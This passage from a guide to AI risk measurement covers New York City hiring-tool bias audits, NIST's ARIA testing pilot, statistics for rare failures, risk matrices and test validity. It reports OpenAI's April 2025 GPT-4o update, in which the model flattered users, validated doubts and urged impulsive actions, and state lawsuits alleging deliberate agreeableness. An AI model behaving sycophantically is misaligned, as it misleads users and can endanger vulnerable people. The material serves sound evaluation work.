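The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 1 to 5 points. The assistant is almost certainly worse in Spanish, but the true gap could be slightly under the 2-point limit. The head of member services can pay for more test questions or improve the Spanish answers. A lack of proof that the gap exceeds 2 points would not justify approving the assistant, because the evidence needs to show that the gap is within the limit.

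### What New York City's audits show

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor reports selection rates and ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Two of the six authors work for the ACLU, which has pressed for stricter rules, but the team published its data and code. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants.

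Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an employer without a published audit may not have broken it. Outsiders cannot tell whether such an employer is ignoring the law or is not covered by it, a problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title. The study found that 18 of 391 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates.

#### Small groups

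In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one ratio was below 0.80. Some low ratios are bound to occur by chance, even when a tool is fair. Suppose a fair tool selects 20% of people overall. In a group of 50, it will select seven or fewer about 19% of the time, which gives a ratio below 0.80. An audit with five such groups has about a 65% chance of finding at least one ratio that low (1 − 0.81⁵).

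Small groups also make real bias hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 20% and 14%, an auditor needs about 610 people in each group. New York lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so Native American and Pacific Islander applicants often have no result. It would be better to publish the counts with a warning, combine several months of data, and talk to members of the group. NIST's Playbook asks organisations to consider biases that affect small groups and even individuals, whom no ratio can cover.

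#### Missing data

Most audits (83%) lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results by assuming that all applicants with missing data belonged to one group and either all succeeded or all failed. On that assumption, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.80. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

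An organisation can narrow the range if it knows the outcomes for people whose group is missing. Suppose the insurer compares members by first language and gets the same counts as before, with 400 of 2,000 members in group A and 70 of 500 in group B on the call list. Another 100 members never stated their language, and 20 of them are on the list. In the worst case for group B, the 80 who are not on the list belong to group B and the 20 who are belong to group A, so the ratio is 0.58. In the best case, the 20 belong to group B and the 80 to group A, so the ratio is 0.90. With language data missing for only 4% of members, the insurer cannot tell whether the ranking meets the four-fifths yardstick.

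The insurer could ask members for the missing details, explain why it wants them, and keep the answers away from the people who run the ranking. It could also estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the errors in those estimates may differ between groups.

In employment, such data may become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. Local Law 144 takes its categories from one of those reports, so the city may have to define its own categories.

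#### Flattering choices

An auditor who wants a favorable result has several ways to get one, many of them legal in New York. Employers can rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so the audit on an employer's website may contain little or nothing about its own hiring. They can also use test data when there is too little real data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats people.

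The choice of metric can also make a tool look fairer than it is. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the metrics, describes how the city first proposed to compare groups' average scores for tools that score applicants, and later the share of each group above the median. The final rules use the median, but an employer may interview only the top few per cent. The insurer's nurses phone the top 1% of all members, so half of each group could score above the median while almost everyone on the call list came from group A. A test should use the same cutoff as the organisation.

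Some companies then overstate their findings. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the published version gave no group sizes. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

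#### Weak enforcement

The city has done little to correct this. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department.

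The department (DCWP) had warned of the problem, testifying on the law that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. It has since agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits. Complaints are a poor way to find bias, since a rejected applicant sees only the decision in their own case.

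The insurer has no such law to follow for its nursing list, so it has even more freedom to choose a flattering test. Before anyone runs the test, the chief medical officer should record the groups, the cutoff, the measure of need and the treatment of missing data in the register. The published result should include the counts, so that an outsider can recalculate the ratio.

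## Testing for unsafe outputs in ordinary use

Suppose a member writes to the insurer's assistant on a Saturday. She says her chest has felt tight since breakfast but it's probably nothing, and asks whether she needs a referral to see her doctor on Monday. The assistant explains the referral rules correctly and offers her a slot on Monday morning, but she could die if the tightness is a heart attack and she waits. She isn't attacking the system, members of every group would get the same answer, and she would probably rate it as helpful.

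To find answers like this, testers have to use the assistant as members will, and people with medical knowledge have to read the replies. They also need a written rule for what counts as unsafe. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rule NIST uses in ARIA, its research programme on what happens when people use AI. Under this rule, an application violates a guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content.

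The insurer's harm register has no limit for needless emergency referrals, and the insurer should add one before testing. An assistant so cautious that it sends every member with a sore throat to an emergency department is unlikely to tell a heart patient to wait, but it will waste members' money, and they will learn to ignore its advice.

### Fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing

ARIA tests every application at three levels. The questions in the table come from the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024).

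| Level | What happens | What it asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts (NIST's "model testing") | A script sends the same questions every time | Do the application and its safeguards perform as claimed? | Anything outside the script, and whether anyone would act on a bad answer |
| Red teaming | People try to make the application fail | How many violations can they produce, and under what conditions? | How often failures happen to people who are not trying |
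| Field testing | Ordinary people use the application for a task, then fill in a questionnaire | How often do people meet helpful or harmful information, how do they see it, and what do they intend to do next? | Rare failures, and errors that users don't notice |

Fixed prompts are cheap, and only they can be repeated exactly after every model update. But they cover only the questions somebody thought to include. The model will probably respond well to "I have severe chest pain, what should I do?", but that prompt does not show what happens when a member mentions her chest in passing. Developers may also have trained their models on published scripts, so the insurer should write its own from real calls to its helpline and keep it private.

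Red teamers show that a failure is possible, and they tend to look for it with cleverly disguised requests, so they could easily spend a week without trying an ordinary question, such as one from a tired member about a referral.

Field testing is the best way to learn how members write, but few of 200 volunteers will have chest pain during the test, and the insurer can't let those who do rely on an untested assistant. The insurer could instead give volunteers written cases to put in their own words, with the worrying symptom as one detail among several, and have a nurse follow the conversations live. The volunteers will still behave less naturally than someone who is frightened or in pain.

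### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried all three levels together once, in a pilot that Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, reported in November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all of them chat systems built on language models. NIST tested them in three harmless scenarios, each of which stands in for a serious risk:

| Scenario | What the application should do | The risk it stands in for |
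|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away later episodes | Easier access to dangerous information, such as information about biological materials |
| Meal Planner | Fit recipes to a person's diet and allergies | Worse performance for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | False content that a model states confidently |

The fixed prompts for the meal planner were eight variations on a Fourth of July barbecue, including one that mentioned the user's own nut allergies and one for a person with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to break the guardrails, for instance by getting the travel application to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned their own meal or trip and then said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. The insurer could usefully adapt that last question by asking its volunteers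 whether they would now call an ambulance, ring the doctor or wait.

Stand-ins let NIST test without handling private data or weapons information, but it is unclear how well they work. Developers put a lot of effort into training models to refuse questions about weapons and presumably very little into training them to withhold the ending of *Friends*, so an application could leak spoilers and still guard dangerous information well. The meal planner is also a doubtful stand-in for bias, because the user states the allergy, while a biased system may react to something the user never mentions. Schwartz and colleagues accept in the design document that each round of ARIA has to establish whether its scenarios approximate the real risks.

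The meal planner resembles the insurer's own problem more closely, because a user states a fact that matters to their health and the application may ignore it.

ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, and ARIA's pilot plan barred participants from advertising that they took part.

### What the annotators recorded

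Seven trained annotators read 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations, according to the tables that NIST (2025) published with the pilot report. Of these, 964 were risk assessments, and the rest covered matters such as style and usefulness. On whether the application had violated a guardrail, the annotators' decisions were:

| Decision | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
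| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| Question did not apply, because of an earlier answer | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Calibration here means bringing the annotators to a common standard. In the design document's procedure, annotators regularly discuss hard cases, then try to settle disagreements by consensus in a formal review. If they still disagree, NIST keeps their separate answers rather than taking a majority vote. Assuming the pilot followed this procedure, the calibrated figures are based on the decisions that stood after discussion.

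Among the clear decisions, the share of violations fell from 29% (185 of 630) to 18% (49 of 267). The calibrated set may contain an easier mix of cases. Some of the drop in the counts may also come from merging duplicate judgements, since the 964 risk assessments amount to nearly two per dialogue. The fall therefore does not show that the annotators had first exaggerated the problem. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter a violation, because the dialogues include those of red teamers who were trying to cause one.

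The "unable to determine" row may be the most useful for anyone planning a test. Annotators could not decide in 15% of the cases where the question applied (111 of 741), even though they had training and reference material and the subjects were television, food and travel. Nurses judging vague descriptions of symptoms may well be unable to decide more often.

The insurer should have two nurses mark each answer separately and record how often they agree before they discuss their marks. If they disagree about whether a member can safely wait, the assistant should not tell that member to wait, so the disagreements form a list of cases to send to a person.

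### Rebuilding one score

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires into a Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10. Higher scores mean more risk. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe the method, which they call a measurement tree: individual answers sit at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below it. The published score for one meal planner can be rebuilt in four steps:

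1. **Fixed prompts.** Annotators' judgements gave 9.00 for failing to work as claimed, 7.00 for replies that did not reflect the question, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for likely user dissatisfaction. The mean is 31.52 / 5 = **6.30**.
2. **Red teaming.** The annotators' labels average 3.74 and the red teamers' own answers 3.05. The mean of the two, before rounding, is **3.39**.
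3. **Field testing.** The annotators' labels average 3.56. The field testers' answers have a median of 2.03. The mean of the two is **2.80**.
4. **Overall.** The top score is the highest of the three levels, which is **6.30**.

The top score equals the highest level in all three published examples. The last column below shows the score that averaging would have given. NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task.

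| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Published score | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Taking the maximum across levels is sensible for a safety test because a good result at one level then cannot hide a bad one at another. If an assistant passes its script but misleads the volunteers, the insurer should not let the pass offset that failure.

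Using the maximum also has drawbacks. It ignores the two lower scores, so the meal planner's field-testing result could double from 2.80 to 5.60 and the published figure would still be 6.30. Chance errors also inflate it. If all three levels had a true score of 3, and each measurement had a standard error of 1, the highest would average about 3.8. The level with the least data has the largest errors, so it is the most likely to produce a falsely high score.

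Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores on fixed prompts come from small samples. They suggest three explanations for the gap between these scores and the field testers' opinions. The field testers may have missed faults that annotators would spot, the model may perform poorly on single scripted questions, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The last explanation has some support, because two of the script's eight prompts begin "Actually, this is what I meant", which would confuse almost anyone who hadn't seen the earlier conversation.

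Below the top level, the index uses averages, which can hide a dangerous failure. In the meal planner's field testing, low-value information scored 7.42 and guardrail violations scored 2.50, with equal weight. If the score for low-value information fell by four points and the score for violations rose by four, the annotators' average would stay at 3.56, even though more people might be getting recipes that could make them ill. NIST intends to explore weights. The insurer's register avoids the problem by giving each harm its own limit, so its rows should not be merged into one score.

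The published scores also have no margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between 6.30 and 2.80 reflects the application or chance variation across a few prompts. NIST does not yet carry the uncertainty in individual answers through to the top score, and it lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the work it still has to do. User opinions in the pilot came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Greenberg and colleagues therefore say that the results should not be used to rank models. They are considering methods such as bootstrapping, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies.

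The three examples also cover only validity and reliability, one of the seven characteristics in the AI RMF, so 6.30 is not a safety rating. The pilot is good evidence that an organisation can run the three levels side by side and that they produce different results, but it is weak evidence about any of the seven applications.

NIST has continued the work with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the elements of an ARIA-style test for others to use. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, offers a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own aims.

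### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the insurer's assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month. Testers run 3,000 realistic conversations, and nurses find no unsafe answers. If those conversations are representative of ordinary use, the assistant could still give unsafe answers in up to about 1 in 1,000 conversations (the 95% upper confidence bound), or about 200 a month.

The calculation behind the register's limit for emergencies works for any number of independent tests, n. If all n are clean, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is very close to 3/n. For 3,000 clean tests, it is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 200 unsafe answers a month.

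Every tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many tests:

| Rate to rule out | Unsafe answers a month at that rate | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

A nurse who needs two minutes to read each conversation would take 10,000 hours to read 300,000 of them, which is more than five years of one person's work. A second AI model could do the first reading, but the insurer would then have to measure how many unsafe answers that model misses. Members will also have 300,000 real conversations in the first six weeks after release. Monitoring has to continue after launch because members will encounter most of the very rare failures before any tester does.

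All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, and the assumption can fail in several ways.

**The sample may contain too few dangerous conversations.** The insurer expects 2,000 members a year to describe emergency symptoms, such as chest pain, out of 2.4 million conversations, or 1 in 1,200. A random sample of 3,000 would include only two or three of them, so finding no failures would provide almost no evidence about how the system handles emergencies. Testing emergencies separately is far better. If 3,000 emergency conversations produce no failures, the 0.1% bound on the failure rate applies to those 2,000 members, which means at most about two failures a year.

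**The tests may repeat one another.** Testers might reach 3,000 conversations by writing 100 cases in 30 wordings each. If the wording made no difference to the assistant, these would count as only 100 tests, and the upper bound would rise to 3%, or 60 members a year with emergency symptoms. The effective number of tests is probably between 100 and 3,000, so the insurer should report the number of distinct cases as well as the number of conversations.

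**The nurses who read the answers may miss some unsafe ones.** If they overlook one in five, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or from 200 unsafe answers a month to 250.

**The test conversations may be too easy.** If staff write in clear, complete sentences and members don't, the 3/n rule's result is correct for the test conversations but may not apply to real ones. No formula can correct for this, so the insurer can only compare its test conversations with real ones and replace those that look unrealistic.

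Teams also commonly cheat, often without meaning to, by counting a repaired failure as a pass. Testers find one failure, the developer fixes it, the same question now gets a safe answer, and the project manager reports 3,000 clean tests. But the repaired assistant is a new version that the developer has adjusted to pass a question everyone already knew about, so it needs to be tested on a fresh set of conversations.

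When the required number of tests is impractical, changing the system is often easier than testing it. The insurer could have the assistant pass any message that mentions a symptom to a nurse. The insurer would then need to test only whether the assistant recognises such messages. This is simpler to test, but ruling out rare misses would still take just as many tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

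None of OpenAI's tests caught a failure that appeared in ordinary use of ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

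OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- **Fixed test sets** generally gave good results. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- **A trial with a small number of users** (an A/B test, which compares two versions) suggested that they liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** who spent time talking to the model did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

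OpenAI had to choose between the experts' unease and the good numbers, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial failed because people tend to like being agreed with, so a measure of how much users liked the answers was bound to favour sycophancy. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, had probably weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

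ARIA's design would have had a better chance of catching the fault, because its annotators read the same dialogues that the users rate. In the meal planner's field tests, the annotators saw more risk than the users did (3.56 against 2.03). For TV spoilers, the users saw more risk than the annotators did (5.00 against 3.58), so the users' opinions are still worth collecting. But the annotators' form would also have needed a question about excessive agreement.

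Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's explanation of what caused its mistake. The main point, that OpenAI overrode its testers, is credible because the company had little to gain by admitting it. OpenAI acknowledges that the model behaved badly and that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for mental health, but it does not say that the update injured anyone. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a harm that affected one user in 100,000 would have affected 5,000 people a week.

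OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can measure them only roughly. The insurer could adopt the same rule. If a nurse who has spent a day with the assistant says it seems too reassuring, the chief medical officer should hold the release until someone has tested for that, even if satisfaction scores are high.

### The state lawsuits of October 2026

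On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and, in some instances, encourage people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about these risks, in breach of state consumer protection laws. They want product changes, stronger user protections, civil penalties and damages.

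Filing a lawsuit does not prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. It also said that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards and that it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter guardrails.

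OpenAI's 2025 admission about GPT-4o supports only part of the states' case. It establishes that one version of the model was too agreeable for a few days, but not that later versions had the same fault or that the fault caused any particular injury. OpenAI describes the fault as an unintended result of training, while the eight states allege that agreeableness was part of the design. Florida, which sued in June 2026, cites OpenAI's statement in its complaint, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

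The courts may not settle how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers either. A transcript, like a red team's finding, cannot establish a rate. Under consumer protection law, much also depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a court could find that the company misled people without determining how common the harm was.

Some of the alleged harms would also be hard to find with any of the three levels of testing as ARIA ran them. A delusion may grow over weeks of conversation, with each reply looking only a little too sympathetic. The pilot required applications to return to the same starting state for each new session, and Schwartz and colleagues left the study of users over longer periods out of its scope. A lonely or anxious member may write to the insurer's assistant every night, even though it isn't meant to be a companion. A few of the assistant's field tests should therefore follow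 the same volunteers for a month, and the nurses should read each volunteer's conversations in order.

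## Turning test results into a level of risk

After 3,000 emergency conversations without a failure, the insurer can be 95% confident that its assistant tells no more than 1 in 1,000 such members to wait. But a failure rate is only one part of a level of risk. To estimate how many members get hurt, the insurer needs four numbers:

| Quantity | Low | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members a year who describe emergency symptoms | 2,000 | 2,000 | Helpline records |
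| Share whom the assistant tells to wait, at most | 0.1% | 0.1% | The test |
| Share of those who follow the advice | 20% | 60% | Nurses' guess |
| Share of those who suffer lasting harm by waiting | 5% | 20% | Doctors' guess |

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.02 serious injuries a year, or one every 50 years. The high figures give 0.24, or about one every four years. More test conversations could lower both estimates but would not narrow the twelvefold gap, which comes entirely from the two guesses.

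The most common criticism of the AI RMF is that it calls for estimates of likelihood and severity without providing a reliable way to make them. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework has no formal method for quantifying risk, whereas security teams have a standard system for scoring software flaws from 0 to 10.

### What NIST concedes

NIST accepts much of this in section 1.2.1 of the AI RMF. It says experts have not agreed on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. It also warns that institutions often develop metrics that reflect something other than the harm, and that people can oversimplify or game them. For example, the insurer might count complaints because its software already does so, and the count would fall if somebody moved the complaints form to a page that members rarely visit.

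Even with a good metric, laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. The system may also be opaque, in which case engineers can only count its failures. If they knew that the assistant ignores symptoms mentioned after a question about referrals, they could predict when it would fail again.

The third difficulty is the lack of a human baseline. Suppose the nurses on the insurer's old helpline told 3 in 1,000 callers with emergency symptoms to wait. An assistant that does so for 1 in 1,000 people in a test looks like an improvement, but the helpline's callers may have had vaguer symptoms than the people in the test, and nurses can hear that someone is short of breath. NIST considers such baselines hard to standardise because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently. Without a baseline, the insurer could reject an assistant that is safer than its helpline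 or accept one that is more dangerous.

NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low. This is easy to forget in a spreadsheet, where a risk left blank usually counts as zero.

### Recording what nobody can measure

Two subcategories of NIST's framework cover risks that go unmeasured. Under Measure 1.1, organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. NIST's Playbook suggests that they also justify each omission and list the metrics they considered but did not use. Under Measure 3.2, organisations consider ways to track risks that current techniques cannot easily assess. Since they only have to consider these methods, an organisation could satisfy Measure 3.2 by holding one meeting, without adopting any of them.

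It's worth recording "will not" and "cannot" separately. If the insurer will not measure a risk because the test costs too much, the chief medical officer can overrule that decision. If nobody knows how to measure it, the insurer needs some other sign of trouble. An entry for a harm of this kind might read:

> Some members may come to rely on the assistant for comfort and put off seeing a doctor. We cannot measure this before release, because our longest field test lasts a month and the harm may take a year to appear. We considered a questionnaire but expect few of these members to answer it. Each month, the head of member services will count the members who had more than 20 conversations, and a nurse will read ten of their histories. If the count doubles, or the nurse finds anyone who delayed care, the chief medical officer will decide within a week whether to restrict the assistant.

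*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) defends this approach. Its guidance is meant to be "measurable or at least documentable", so that an auditor can check whether an organisation followed a practice even when nobody can yet measure the probability or consequences of the risk. For instance, an auditor could check that the nurse read ten histories in March. But an organisation can complete every documented step and still not know how large the risk is.

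### Seventeen assessments without a level of risk

The US government ran into this problem in 2024. An executive order of October 2023 had told nine federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as water and power. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then compared all 17 assessments with six activities drawn from federal guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the results:

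| Activity | Assessments that fully did it (of 17) | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two left out details, such as sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 | Only one gave any likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both the size and the probability of harm |
| Identify safeguards | 16 | One did not address them |
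| Match safeguards to risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

The agencies could list uses of AI and possible safeguards, but could not say how much protection each use needed. According to GAO, agencies that had not evaluated the level of each risk had trouble matching safeguards to risks. One assessment described safeguards against attacks that use AI without linking them to any particular risk, so a water company reading it would not know which safeguard to pay for first.

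The agencies said that 90 days was too short, that uses of AI were changing quickly, and that there was little data about them. Most had also followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which did not include likelihood, a level of risk or a match between safeguards and risks. The agencies left out the same things, so the template is probably a large part of the reason. But a better template would not supply the missing data. GAO checked whether an assessment contained a likelihood, so an agency could have passed with a poor guess.

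Progress since then has been slow. In August 2024, DHS issued a new template that covered percentages or rankings and matching safeguards to risks. GAO found that the template still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed to fix this and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked the original executive order in January 2025, and a review of infrastructure policy that began that March paused related work. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027. NIST published a concept note in April 2026 for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure.

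### How a risk matrix misleads

An organisation that needs a level of risk quickly will often use a 5-by-5 matrix. Staff score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The insurer's scales might look like this:

| Score | Likelihood (events a year) | Severity (loss per event) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 | Under $100 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | $100 to $999 |
| 3 | 10 to 99 | $1,000 to $9,999 |
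| 4 | 100 to 999 | $10,000 to $99,999 |
| 5 | 1,000 or more | $100,000 or more |

Suppose the assistant could cause two harms. In harm A, it quotes too low a charge for a clinic visit, and the member pays $200 more than expected. In harm B, it tells a member that a major treatment is covered when it isn't, and the member gets a bill for $500,000.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 100 | 0.5 |
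| Loss per event | $200 | $500,000 |
| Matrix score | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected loss a year | $20,000 | $250,000 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B costs members 12.5 times as much. This is partly because the scores are only ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. Each step on these scales is roughly a tenfold increase, so adding the scores would make more sense than multiplying them. A and B would then tie at 6, which still hides the difference.

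The cells also cover very wide ranges of expected loss. Any harm with 100 to 999 events a year and a loss of $100 to $999 per event gets the same score as A, so its expected loss could be anywhere from $10,000 to nearly $1 million a year. B's cell starts near zero and has no upper limit.

Replacing the matrix with expected loss doesn't settle which risk ranks first, because B has never happened and its likelihood is a guess. If the true figure is 0.01 events a year, B's expected loss is only $5,000 and A comes first again. The order changes at 0.04 events a year, or one every 25 years. By the 3/n rule for rare failures, the insurer would need 75 years without an event to be 95% confident that the rate was below that. Seventy-five insurers could pool one year's records instead, if their assistants and members were similar enough.

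The insurer can still make a sensible decision today. If it thinks rates of 0.5 and 0.01 events a year are equally plausible, the average is 0.255, which gives an expected annual loss of $127,500. B remains the priority unless the insurer is about 94% sure that the lower rate is right.

Even a correct expected loss doesn't show how severely each person is affected. A $500,000 bill could bankrupt a family, while 2,500 surprise charges of $200 would add up to the same sum and probably bankrupt nobody. Expected loss also omits harms that produce no bill, such as a missed call from a nurse. The insurer should therefore use expected loss to compare harms that consist mainly of lost money, and keep separate limits for injuries and unfair treatment.

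### Does the test measure the right thing?

All these calculations assume that a test measures what its name suggests. The degree to which it does is its construct validity. Nobody can directly observe a construct, such as safety or a patient's need for care, so testers infer it from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), which NIST's Playbook cites, argues that many harms come from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need is a clear example.

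Jacobs and Wallach set out several ways to check for a mismatch. Five of them apply directly to the insurer's emergency test:

| Type of validity | Question | How the emergency test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover every important part of the construct? | It has plenty of chest pain but no strokes |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Nurses who read real conversations find five times as many failures |
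| Discriminant | Does it avoid mainly measuring something else? | Nearly all failures are in long messages, whatever the symptom |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Versions with better scores lead to just as many incidents |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on it? | The developer tunes the assistant to send everyone to hospital |

The predictive check is the most useful for estimating risk, but it needs data collected after release. The insurer should save the test results for every version, along with the incidents that followed, so that it can compare them.

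In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach and colleagues recommend separating four things that evaluators often treat as one: a broad concept, a precise definition, an instrument and the resulting measurements. For the insurer, the broad concept is "unsafe advice". A precise definition might be "telling someone with any of 40 listed symptoms to wait more than an hour". The instrument is the set of conversations and the nurses' marking guide, and the measurements are the resulting marks.

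Separating the definition of a harm from the test for it helps people work out what they disagree about. A doctor who thinks an hour is too long wants a different definition, and an engineer who thinks the conversations are too easy wants a better test. Running more conversations of the same kind would not address either objection.

Published benchmarks often fall short of these standards. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models. Some benchmarks may still be useful, and a deployer may be able to write a good test of its own. But in early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance on the subject, still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

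In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that the choice of measure shapes what people count as a risk, how severe they think it is and how they judge possible remedies. If the insurer scores only single answers, it will probably buy a filter that checks single answers and miss harm that builds up over months of conversation.

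#### NIST's evaluation platform

One threat to validity is that a model may have seen the test questions during training. In July, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on private data (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply the datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model in the same way.

AITE began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and with results from one model. NIST (2026) aims to expand AITE to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. Unlike the published ARIA scores, the scores on AITE's public leaderboard will include measures of uncertainty.

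The insurer could eventually offer NIST a set of emergency conversations, with members' details removed, to learn how well leading models handle them without letting developers train on the answers. In the first phase, though, NIST will accept very few new tests. AITE measures how well a model performs a task, so a deployer would still have to work out how many people a failure would harm and how badly.

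### Attempts to calculate risk

In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) pointed out that numerical risk assessments had succeeded in other fields, both alone and combined with reviews of an organisation's processes. They thought it reasonable to explore such assessments for AI, and researchers have since tried several approaches.

#### Scoring from past incidents

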